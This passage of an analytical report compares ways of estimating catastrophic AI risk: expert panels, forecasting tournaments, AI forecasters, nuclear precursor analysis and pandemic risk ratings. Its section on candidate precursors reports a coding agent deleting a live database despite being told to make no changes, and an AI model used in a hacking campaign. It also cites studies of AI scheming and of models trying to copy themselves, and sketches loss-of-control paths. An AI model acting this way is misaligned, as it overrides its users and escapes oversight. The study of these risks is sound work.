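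Cooke's method corrects for overconfidence better than the other methods, but its test questions have to resemble the real one. An analyst could test AI experts on next year's benchmark scores or cybercrime losses. Ten or twenty such questions would identify an overconfident expert, but they could not show whether an expert who gives a catastrophe a probability of 0.1% should have said 0.01%.

### How the two panels asked

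Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among the five severity levels for each risk. Under "business as usual", which assumes no additional AI-specific safeguards, the experts put an average of at least 10 points on "catastrophic" for 18 of the 24 risks. Weapons and cyberattacks received 21.0%, almost the same as dangerous capabilities, and power centralisation received 18.0%. When the experts assumed "pragmatic" safeguards, the figure for dangerous capabilities fell to 12%, but all 24 risks stayed at 5% or more.

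The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-term predictions. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives results from the May and June 2026 survey, which defines a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of the world's population, over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gives an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 a 0.08% chance if AI progress is slow, and a 1% chance if progress is rapid enough for AI to match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then. The UK ratings would be "very low" in the slow case and on the border between "low" and "medium" in the rapid one.

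The table lists the differences between the two questions and a rough estimate of how much of the 70-fold gap each could explain.

| Difference | Saeri and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that counts | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion lost, or equivalent intangible harm | Over 10% of people die | Up to about 50 times |
| Safeguards | No additional ones | Whatever the expert expects | Up to about 1.8 times |
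| Period | Five years | About four and a half years | About 1.1 times |
| Panel | AI risk specialists, each rating familiar risks | AI experts | Unknown, perhaps several times |
| Answer format | 100 points over five levels | One probability | Unknown, perhaps large |
| Combined answer | Mean | Median | Unknown, perhaps large |

The effects overlap, so they cannot simply be multiplied together.

### How much the definition explains

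The probabilities from the institute's own panel depend heavily on the threshold. The panel also estimated the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance by 2031, more than fifty times what the same experts gave for the larger catastrophe. Superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic, at 70% by 2050.

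Fifty deaths is a much lower threshold than a million, so 16% is probably too high for the deaths and losses that Saeri and colleagues count as catastrophic. The institute's forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and either could kill 50 people without approaching a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But the institute's question leaves out intangible harms such as the collapse of democracy. Excluding those harms, its forecasters' probability for a level 5 event should lie between 0.3% and 16%.

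A third panel used a threshold in between. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity about a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% a year if language models reached certain abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Over five years, these become 1.5% and 7.3%, and they cover only one type of disaster.

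The Delphi panel also rated harms that accumulate slowly, including unemployment and environmental damage, while the institute's lower threshold applied to a single event. Losses that accumulate can reach the catastrophic threshold of $100 billion much more easily. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, and five such years would exceed the threshold without any single disaster. AI causes only part of those losses, but an expert who added up such losses over time would give a much higher probability than one who pictured a sudden attack.

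The real gap is also wider than it looks, because the 21.5% covers one risk out of 24, while the institute asked about AI catastrophes of every kind. If the 18 highest risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. Saeri and colleagues warn against this calculation because they did not ask for a joint probability and the risks are probably linked. But the chance of at least one catastrophe cannot be lower than the chance of one from dangerous capabilities alone. So the Delphi panel was more worried than the institute's panel, even after a generous allowance for the threshold.

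### Who answered, and in what form

Part of the remaining difference may come from recruitment. Saeri and colleagues found experts through a database, recommendations, professional networks and a public form where people could nominate themselves. Of the 826 people they invited through the database and recommendations, 20% completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more likely to accept. Each expert then rated only the risks they knew about, and people often specialise in what worries them.

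The answer format may also have raised the Delphi figures. An expert with no idea how to divide 100 points among the five levels could put 20 on each, and 20% is close to what the panel gave its highest risks. Psychologists call this pull towards an even split "partition dependence". It cannot fully explain the figures, because the experts gave some risks much less than 20%. Working in whole points could also raise the figures for small risks. An expert who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-a-thousand chance would have to choose between 0 and 1 point, and 1 is ten times too high.

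The choice of average also matters. If 80 experts say 1% and 20 say 60%, the mean is 12.8% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues report means and say that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. A minority with very high estimates could therefore have raised the means well above the typical expert's estimate.

Saeri and colleagues say their figures "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies", and that they chose 10% as a reference point for comparing risks. They also argue that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. That argument holds only if the figures are roughly accurate as probabilities, which the study cannot show. Its ranking of risks depends less on the format, since the experts rated every risk the same way.

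### Percentages and odds

The answer format especially affects estimates of very small probabilities. In its research on existential risk, the institute asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction. Those who saw examples of rare events and then answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", gave median estimates many thousands of times lower than those who answered in percentages. A person who thinks something is very unlikely can write "1%" without much thought, but when answering in odds can just as easily write "1 in 10 million". The examples may also have pulled answers down, so the lower estimates are not necessarily closer to the truth.

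Odds can also mislead readers. In five experiments on health risks, people judged a risk written as "1 in 13" to be higher than the same risk written as "10 in 130". Experts with settled views and superforecasters who work with probabilities every day are probably less sensitive to wording. But an organisation that wants to tell a "very low" risk from a "low" one has to distinguish 0.1% from 0.5%, and a change of format could easily move an answer that far.

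### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already tested whether discussion could bring forecasters closer to agreement. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 domain experts and superforecasters made predictions from June to October 2022 and tried to persuade one another. The medians for all causes in the table below come from *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and those for AI come from *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

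| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of people die within five years, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The AI experts disagreed with each other even more than with the superforecasters. The middle half of the experts' estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction ran from 0.25% to 12%, a 48-fold range, while the two groups' medians differed by a factor of eight.

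Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. They suggest that people who do not expect the outcome to embarrass them look for evidence that confirms their views. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. They also overestimated how worried the others were. The quality of the debate may also help explain why views changed so little. Some participants complained that few people in their group joined in, and that some forecasts were incoherent because they gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050.

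A smaller project brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. The participants looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would most change their minds. Such questions could at least show what each side would accept as evidence.

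By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a simple rule that assumed no change.

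These scores do not help to choose between the groups' long-term forecasts, because participants who did well on the short-term questions were neither more nor less worried about existential risk. The experts were less wrong about AI progress, but that is not enough reason to trust their risk forecasts more, since a person can predict that AI will improve and still misjudge whether it will kill anyone.

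### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, a dashboard of forecasts by AI models. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests, with only one model per family. The first four were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. According to the institute, each model searches the web every week, reads sources and submits its probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the median of the four forecasts. The expert figures below come instead from the institute's human panel.

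| Forecast | AIRO | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused catastrophe within 12 months | 0.01% | – |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 | 6% | 2% |
| AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Catastrophe from any cause by 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |

The risk rises steeply in the models' forecasts. Their figure of 0.47% by the end of 2030 averages about 0.11% a year, eleven times their figure for the first 12 months. Forecasts for 2050 range from 1.5% for Opus 5 to 7.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Each model's forecast for 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 under the assumption that AI abilities would grow faster over the next six months than the model had forecast.

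A model can answer hundreds of questions without fatigue, so AIRO can ask about many sizes of harm, including 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage. Forecasts at several thresholds show how quickly the probability falls as the harm grows, which the two human panels leave unclear. But the four models' forecasts are not independent, because the models learned from much of the same text and their web searches can presumably find the human forecasts they are supposed to supplement.

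On ordinary questions, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a test that combines questions from prediction markets with questions based on economic and political data. By July 2026, several AI systems were statistically level with superforecasters on it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. Good Judgment supplies superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness.

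In a more recent comparison using current human forecasts, ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI bots by 0.26 points per question, a margin that chance could easily explain (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

Forecasters who are equally accurate on ordinary questions may not be equally accurate on catastrophes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested how well AI models forecast quantities that grow faster and faster and may then suddenly collapse. In one test, the models saw the early growth of 50 simulated epidemics and gave a range for later infections. The epidemics then peaked and shrank after a public health intervention. More capable models made worse forecasts, with a rank correlation of −0.62 between ability and accuracy. When growth was linear, with the same kind of sudden drop, the correlation was +0.61.

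The stronger models had detected the exponential growth and extended it too far, which raised the top of their ranges much more than the bottom. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in real data on COVID-19, measles, American house prices and hyperinflation. Telling the models what they were forecasting solved the problem for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. One model, forecasting Brazilian prices from the 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stop the inflation but then gave median forecasts about seven million times too high.

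A yes-or-no question can hide a large error in a numerical forecast. Suppose the question is whether infections will exceed 1,000, and they reach 1,200. A model that predicted 2,000 and one that predicted 2 billion would both score well. In a test based on a strategy game, stronger models did better on yes-or-no questions but worse on long-range numerical questions about the same games.

The finding matters for AIRO because AIRO selects its forecasters by their score on the same capability index that Merrill and colleagues used. AI progress has also been fast and might slow down. If the AIRO models extend the trend too far, they could overestimate the risk, and their forecast for 2050 is three times that of the human experts. But AIRO's models are newer than those in the experiments, do their own research, and forecast the probability of an event instead of the future value of a series. The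 experiments are a reason to doubt that a good benchmark record carries over to forecasts of AI catastrophe, but they don't show whether AIRO's forecasts are too high or too low.

### Can anyone check these forecasts?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody can check forecasts of human extinction from AI. Forecasters have no suitable past cases or theory from which to calculate a probability, so they rely on judgement. A good track record is little reason to trust that judgement, because ordinary scoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor show, barely registers errors about rare events.

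One thought experiment compares a perfect forecaster, F, with a slightly worse one, G, who never gives a probability below 1%. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G's forecasts are wrong on only 1% of questions. On those questions, G scores about a hundredth of a point worse than F on average under a logarithmic score, which is about one ten-thousandth of a point across all questions. Luck affects the scores so much more that F would need about 100 million forecasts to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. Under the Brier score, which squares the errors, F would need about a trillion.

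These numbers depend on the design of the test. Narayanan and Kapoor give F and G different questions. If both answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. A test of only rare events could be much shorter. Suppose 300 independent events each have a 1 in 10,000 chance. G expects three of them to happen and puts the chance of none happening at 5%, when it is actually 97%. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore show that someone greatly overestimates small probabilities.

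Such a test would have to use events like earthquakes or bank failures, and skill at forecasting those may not extend to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to an expert on elections who announces that aliens will land within a year. Few people would treat the expert's record on elections as a reason to believe the prediction.

They also expect estimates of AI risk to be too high, and they find the reasons for underestimation less persuasive. People who believe that AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates, because the penalty is infinite for anyone who says 0% for an event that then happens. But the tournament's forecasters made a large error in the opposite direction by underestimating AI progress.

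Karger and colleagues accept that even skilled people have limited ability to anticipate unprecedented events, but they still see value in forecasting methods for high-stakes debates. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, propose scoring what can be scored now, such as how well people predict each other's judgements and how insightful their explanations are. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that predicting other forecasters leads to the truth only if more effort brings people closer to it. With little evidence to find, participants may just copy the last published median.

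Combining forecasts can also improve accuracy. In the tournament, the group median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts on the questions the institute could score. But combining forecasts doesn't remove any bias they share.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather use forecasting for AI milestones and economic effects, where forecasts can soon be checked against outcomes. Some of the Delphi panel's estimates are high enough to be checked in a similar way. If 18 risks each have at least a 10% chance of reaching the catastrophic level by September 2030, the expected number that do so is at least 1.8, whether or not the risks are linked. If none does, that will count against the estimates, though only weakly if the risks tend to occur together. The institute's 0.3% is much harder to test, because a period without a catastrophe is 99.7% likely if the figure is right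 and 97% likely if the true risk is ten times as high.

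## Can near misses be counted instead?

A forecast as low as 0.3% is hard to test by waiting for a catastrophe, but near misses are more common and can also be informative. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been scoring them for decades. In 1978, Lewis and colleagues asked it to apply the *Reactor Safety Study*'s event trees and fault trees to real events. The commission set up the Accident Sequence Precursor programme to do this in the summer of 1979, a few months after Three Mile Island. A precursor is a real event that went part of the way to a catastrophe, and the programme's analysts estimate how likely it was to go the rest of the way.

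### How analysts score an event

By law, American nuclear plants must report failures of safety equipment. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes compliance as almost complete, because NRC inspectors work permanently at every plant and the penalties are severe. Analysts screen the reports against fixed criteria and discard about 85% of them. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 reports in 2024. Of these, 24 needed closer study and nine turned out to be precursors. An inspection found a tenth precursor that the plant had not reported.

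To study an event, an analyst enters what went wrong into a computer model of the plant. Equipment that failed gets a failure probability of 1, and the rest keeps its usual probability. The analyst also allows for the chance that operators would have fixed the problem in time. The model then gives the conditional probability of core damage, the chance that the reactor's fuel would have been damaged given what had already happened.

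The plant in the earlier example has two cooling systems that each fail 1 time in 100. If a pipe breaks and the first system fails, the conditional probability of a meltdown is 1 in 100 if the systems fail independently, but about 1 in 9 if they share a power supply that causes a tenth of their failures.

Sometimes a fault lasts for months without causing an emergency, such as a backup generator that could not have started but was never needed. The analyst then calculates how much the fault raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) gives the cut-offs for both kinds of event.

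| Conditional probability, or increase in probability | Classification |
|---|---|
| At least 1 in a million | Precursor |
| At least 1 in 10,000 | Important precursor |
| At least 1 in 1,000 | Significant precursor, which the NRC reports to Congress |

For emergencies such as a sudden shutdown, the cut-off for counting an event as a precursor can be higher, depending on the plant. A 2024 transformer fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana scored 6 in a million, below the cut-off there of 18 in a million, so it did not count.

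### The hole in the reactor at Davis-Besse

The last event to score above 1 in 1,000 was discovered in early 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Workers repairing cracked nozzles on top of the reactor found that leaking coolant had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless steel lining still held back the high-pressure water, and it was not designed to do so. *Reactor Vessel Head Degradation* attributes the discovery to chance.

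Later that year the owner found two more faults. Loose debris could have clogged the sump, the pit that collects spilled water for the emergency system to reuse, and could also have wrecked the high-pressure pumps. The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) assesses all three faults together because they had existed at the same time for at least a year. It estimates that together they raised the probability of core damage over one year by 6 in 1,000. The pump fault alone would have raised it by only a few in a million.

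A single path accounts for about four-fifths of the total. The analysts estimated a 3% chance that the lining would burst and open a large hole during the year, compared with the usual 5 in a million for a break of that size. They estimated a 20% chance that the sump would clog after such a break, and an 80% chance that cooling would then fail permanently. Multiplying these three estimates gives 0.0048.

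None of these three numbers came from counting accidents. The 3% depended on experts' judgement of how large the hole had been a year earlier and how fast it was growing. The 20% was the geometric mean of a range of plausible values. The analysts did not calculate a formal error range, but when they varied their assumptions about the sump, the total ranged from around 5 in 1,000 to nearly 1 in 10. The event was a serious near miss under any of these assumptions, but its exact score is much less certain.

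### From near misses to a rate

Analysts can estimate a rough accident rate by adding up the scores and dividing by the years of operation. Suppose a group of reactors has three precursors in 500 reactor-years, with conditional probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000. The sum is 0.00112, and dividing by 500 gives 0.00000224, or about 2 in a million per reactor-year. By the rule of three, 500 reactor-years without a meltdown only rule out rates above 0.6% per reactor-year. That limit is about 2,700 times higher than the precursor estimate, which gets its extra precision from the plant model.

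The worst of the three events contributes 89% of the total, and real data are also lopsided. The NRC identified 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and two of them accounted for about 65% of the combined risk.

The estimated rate of severe core damage has fallen a great deal over the long run. Analysts used the precursors of 1969 to 1979 to estimate a rate of 2.3 in 1,000 per reactor-year, 46 times Rasmussen's central estimate. For 1980 and 1981, the estimate was 1.6 in 10,000. The NRC's list of significant precursors, which leaves out Three Mile Island because its core melted, shows a similar fall.

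| Period | Significant precursors |
|---|---|
| 1969–1979 | 41 |
| 1980–1989 | 12 |
| 1990–1999 | 3 |
| 2000–2023 | 1 |

The programme's methods changed, so Sattison warns against using its reports to measure the overall trend in risk. Early screening missed many failures of single components, so the old counts are too low. Early calculations were also cruder and may have overstated the danger of some events. But a fall from 41 to 1, while more reactors were running, is hard to explain by changes in method alone. *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) attributes the fall to the improvements that followed Three Mile Island. The decline has since levelled off, with no significant trend in the total number of precursors between 2015 and 2024.

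### Counting the same danger twice

*The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program* (Johnson and Rasmuson, 1996) showed that adding up the conditional probabilities of an accident given each near miss tends to overestimate the accident rate. Suppose a pipe breaks 100 times in 10,000 reactor-years, and cooling fails after one of those breaks, causing a meltdown. The true rate is one meltdown in 10,000 reactor-years. An analyst who scores the 99 harmless breaks at 1 in 100 each and the meltdown at 1 gets a total of 1.99, almost double the right answer.

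Scoring each event after seeing how far it went counts the risk that a break leads to a meltdown twice, once across the 99 near misses and again in the meltdown itself. Scoring all 100 breaks at 1 in 100 would give the correct total of 1. Wheatley and colleagues make the same objection to giving Three Mile Island a probability of 1, since the valve that stuck open there might have closed.

Double counting can also happen within a single analysis. The NRC's models already assume that a backup generator is out of service for maintenance about 1.5% of the time. An analyst who adds a known maintenance period without removing that allowance counts the same downtime twice. Statisticians have proposed several corrections for the summed rate. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data* compares four methods on events from 1990 to 1993, but notes that the true rate is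 unknown, so the comparison cannot show how far off each method is.

The model may also leave out the relevant path to an accident. Wheatley and colleagues cite a finding that the NRC's models did not capture 30% of American precursors between 2000 and 2010. The Browns Ferry fire of 1975 has the highest score on the list of significant precursors, 4 in 10. In 2024 most of the NRC's plant models still did not cover internal fires, floods or both, so analysts had to assess those hazards separately.

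### What the AI databases record

AI has no comparable programme, but the AI Incident Database gathers press reports and submissions from the public and groups them by incident. The MIT tracker runs those reports through a language model in two stages. Mylius explains that the first stage summarises the incident and sorts it by type of risk and cause, including whether a person or an AI system was responsible and whether the harm was intended. The second stage rates each type of harm on the five-level severity scale, using only a list of the harms because commentary in the original articles had led to errors.

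In early spot checks, the tool's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two levels for about a fifth of incidents. Even one level is a large error for financial loss, because each of the middle levels covers a hundredfold range. Mistakes were more common for harms that the scale describes in words. The MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) warns that language models sometimes invent details and tend to bunch their ratings together. The Repository also reports that the tool agrees with a consensus of experts about as well as two experts agree with each other.

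A severity rating measures the harm an incident caused, so even a perfect one would not measure how close the incident came to catastrophe. Because the hole at Davis-Besse injured nobody, it would get the lowest score for physical harm.

Many incidents also never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the incident has to fit the database's definition. If half of cases pass each filter, fewer than 2% get through all six, but if 90% pass each one, 53% do. Databases are likely to include a chatbot's shocking reply that spreads on social media but miss a terrorism case that officials keep secret, which is a serious gap for anyone estimating the risk of catastrophic misuse.

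Press coverage favours some companies and some harms over others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that the databases over-represent large companies in the English-speaking world. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as emotional dependence rarely produce a distinct event to report.

Changes in the count over time are also hard to interpret. Journalists report more incidents when AI attracts more attention, but they may lose interest in a type of failure once it becomes routine. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that growing under-reporting is probably the larger effect. A rising count could therefore reflect more danger, more use of AI or more press attention, and danger could be growing even if the count is flat.

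### Why a count is not a precursor analysis

To treat an AI incident as a precursor, an analyst has to know what else would have had to go wrong. A thousand incidents that each had a 1 in a billion chance of leading to a catastrophe add up to a 1 in a million chance. A single incident with a 1 in 100 chance carries 10,000 times that risk, but it adds only one to the count.

The four-step example from the discussion of risk models illustrates the calculation. The steps after the initial attempt had probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.02. The table gives the chance that an attempt would have gone on to cause a catastrophe, depending on how far it got.

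| Last step completed | Conditional probability, original estimates | If every step is three times likelier |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.01% | 0.27% |
| Second | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Third | 2% | 6% |

The two columns differ by a factor of 27 after the first step, but only by a factor of three after the third. The closer a near miss came to catastrophe, the less its score depends on guesses about the remaining steps. But most recorded AI incidents would fall early on any path to catastrophe, where the score depends most on those guesses.

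AI risk analysts have much less information to work with than nuclear engineers do. Jackson and colleagues observe that experts dispute both the structure of catastrophic AI scenarios and the numbers in them. Ziosi and colleagues describe the evidence on how well safeguards work as severely limited, so an analyst who knows which safeguard stopped an incident still can't say how often that safeguard would have failed.

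The incident records also contain too little detail. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public databases lack activity logs, system details and information about the tools the system was using. Without these, it may be impossible to tell whether an agent misread an instruction or deliberately evaded it, and the two would belong to different paths to catastrophe.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) separates the chance that a system fails from the chance that a failure causes harm. Estimating the first requires records of failures that someone caught in time. Aviation has a well-established confidential system for reporting these failures, but AI services generally have no equivalent. New laws will only partly fix this. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but according to Time, only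 the most safety-critical incidents meet the reporting threshold, so a failure that someone caught before it did damage could easily go unreported.

### Candidate precursors for misuse and loss of control

For misuse, a precursor would be a real attempt to cause serious harm in which AI helped the attacker overcome at least one obstacle before something else stopped the attempt. For example, someone might intend to release a dangerous virus and get useful laboratory advice from an AI model, but then fail to obtain the materials. A student asking a chatbot about the virus out of curiosity would not count.

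Cyber attacks provide the clearest real cases so far. In late 2025 Anthropic disclosed that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to do most of the work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and had broken into a small number of them. Claude sometimes invented login details or exaggerated what it had found, which slowed the attackers down. The hackers had completed two steps towards a catastrophe by gaining access to a capable model and using it against real targets. But they were spying, so a catastrophe would also have required destructive intent, a critical target and a failure to recover. The model's unreliability was another obstacle, and it is the one most likely to disappear as models improve, so a score from 2025 would soon be out of date.

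The path to loss of control might begin with a system acting against its operators' wishes. The system would then need enough access to do great damage, and people would have to fail to notice, stop or reverse what it did. In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a company's live database after its user had told it to make no changes. The agent had taken the first step and had some of the access needed for the second, but the damage was small and the user recovered the data. The unintended actions by AI agents that Narayan described to Parliament might also count as near misses.

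*Scheming in the wild* (2026) searches posts on the social network X for a more worrying kind of event, scheming, in which an AI system secretly pursues aims that its users or developers do not share. According to the study, the true rate is probably higher than its data suggest, because many users would not recognise such behaviour and companies may forbid their programmers to share transcripts. How much even a confirmed case matters would depend on what the system could have done next, and public posts seldom contain enough information to determine that.

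Laboratory tests belong in a separate category from near misses. If researchers remove a model's safeguards and it then tries to copy itself, nothing has gone wrong in the outside world. The result can still help estimate the probability of one step toward a catastrophe, much as a bench test of a pump helps estimate the risk of a reactor accident.

### Do small accidents and large ones share causes?

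People who track minor incidents often assume that reducing them will also prevent disasters. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer who argued in the 1930s that for every accident that causes a major injury, 29 similar ones cause minor injuries and 300 cause none. Safety managers drew this ratio as a triangle, and many concluded that reducing the minor accidents at the base would also reduce the major injuries at the top.

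Critics, including the safety engineer Fred Manuele, object that nobody can check the ratio because Heinrich's records are lost. They also argue that severe accidents often have different causes from minor ones. An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people in 2005, although the site's personal injury rate had looked good. Investigators found that BP had relied too heavily on that rate, which reflected slips and falls more than the condition of pipes and tanks.

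The nuclear data also fit the triangle badly. Of the 74 precursors at plants between 2015 and 2024, the two most serious accounted for about 65% of the combined risk. A manager who judged progress by the number of precursors could easily have missed this.

The assumption looks even weaker for AI. A better filter could halve a chatbot's offensive replies without changing the risk of an engineered pandemic. Some minor incidents, such as an agent ignoring a limit on what it may do, probably do share causes with catastrophes. Heinrich's own ratio was for similar accidents, and the NRC's programme likewise counts only events that could lead to core damage. An AI programme would have to select incidents in the same way.

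### How one near miss can change an estimate

Wheatley and colleagues observe that every major nuclear accident had precursors. In September 1977 a relief valve at Davis-Besse opened nine times and then stuck open. A similar valve stuck open at Three Mile Island eighteen months later. In all, five of the significant precursors between 1971 and 1978 involved relief valves that did not close properly.

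Corcoran (2004), in *Defining and Analyzing Precursors*, cautions that anyone can identify precursors after a disaster. The NRC scored these events only after Three Mile Island. It gave the one at Davis-Besse 1 in 1,000, among the lowest scores on the list, so an analyst who looked only at the highest scores would have missed it. Sattison recommends also ranking types of precursor by how often they occur, which would have drawn more attention to the valves.

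A near miss can also change a probability estimate long before any disaster. Suppose an analyst of the four-step example is 95% confident in the original estimates and gives a 5% chance that every step is three times as likely. The average five-year chance of a catastrophe is then 1.8%, or "medium" on the UK register's scale. An attempt should complete the third step about once in 25 years if the original estimates are right, and about once a year if the higher ones are.

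| In the first year | Weight on the higher estimates | Five-year chance | UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 5% | 1.8% | Medium |
| One attempt completes the third step | 33% | 9.5% | High |
| None does | 2% | 0.9% | Low |

A single near miss raises the rating by one band, and a year without near misses lowers it by one. By contrast, a year without a catastrophe would barely change the estimate.

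A year without reported near misses is good evidence of low risk only if someone would have noticed and reported one. Nuclear regulators can rely on inspectors and mandatory reports to learn of near misses. For AI, *Scheming in the wild* concludes that without developers' internal monitoring data, nobody can tell how much goes unreported.

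## How do governments rate a pandemic unlike any before?

Health planners have more history to draw on than anyone who studies AI catastrophes. There have been several pandemics in the past century, and many smaller outbreaks that died out early. But a pandemic usually starts with a pathogen to which few people are immune, so planners have to rate an event whose cause they can't identify in advance. The UK has published much of its method, and a public inquiry has examined how that method failed before COVID-19.

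### Choosing the worst plausible case

UK officials rate a reasonable worst-case scenario rather than pandemics in general. To choose the scenario, they consult experts, discard highly unlikely extremes and take the worst version that remains. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar method for 22 health risks, described in its *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026). Analysts first identify the forces that will shape a risk over the next five years, such as medical technology and public behaviour. They then assume that each force develops in a way that would make the outcome severe. They estimate the scenario's likelihood and the harm it would do only after the scenario is complete.

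The pandemic scenario in the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025) assumes that half the population, about 33.5 million people, falls ill. Of these, 4% need hospital treatment and 2.5% die, which would give 1.34 million patients and up to 840,000 deaths. The scenario also assumes that nothing the government or the public does slows the spread. UKHSA adapts the same scenario for influenza and puts the economic cost at £1.9 trillion.

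UKHSA's analysts estimate likelihood from historical precedents, expert judgement, models, and existing or upcoming safeguards such as vaccines. Where they rely on judgement, they turn words into percentages with a "probability yardstick" borrowed from intelligence analysis. Its lowest term, "remote chance", means 0–5% and covers the bottom three of the register's five bands. An analyst who calls an unprecedented event a remote chance therefore still has to choose between "very low", "low" and "medium".

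In 2026 the UK government gave a future pandemic, including one from an unknown pathogen, a likelihood of 5–25% ("high") and the top impact score, "catastrophic". That impact score covers a very wide range. In the 2025 edition, the top score for deaths starts at just over 1,000, and the pandemic scenario's 840,000 deaths are more than 800 times that threshold. On the AI severity scale, that many deaths would only reach level 4, although the economic cost would raise the scenario to level 5.

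### A likelihood from three pandemics

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* quotes a note that civil servants gave Matt Hancock when he became health secretary in 2018. The note put the chance of an influenza pandemic at 3% in any year, "based on 3 pandemics in the 20th century", and the deaths in the reasonable worst case at 750,000. A 3% annual chance is 14% over five years, which is within the band that the register used in 2026.

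These two figures describe different events. The century's three pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, and only the first came near the severity of the worst case. Counting that one alone gives 1% a year, or 4.9% over five years, just below the line between "medium" and "high". The note based its likelihood on all pandemics and its impact on the worst one, which overstates the chance of a pandemic that severe. The pandemic entry in the 2025 register does not explain its likelihood band, so a reader cannot tell whether officials still combine the figures this way.

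A frequency model can avoid the mismatch by estimating how likely each level of severity is. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021) built one in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, using a worldwide record of epidemics since 1600. They defined an epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold over the four centuries, so they let that rate change over time but assumed that the distribution of intensities kept the same shape.

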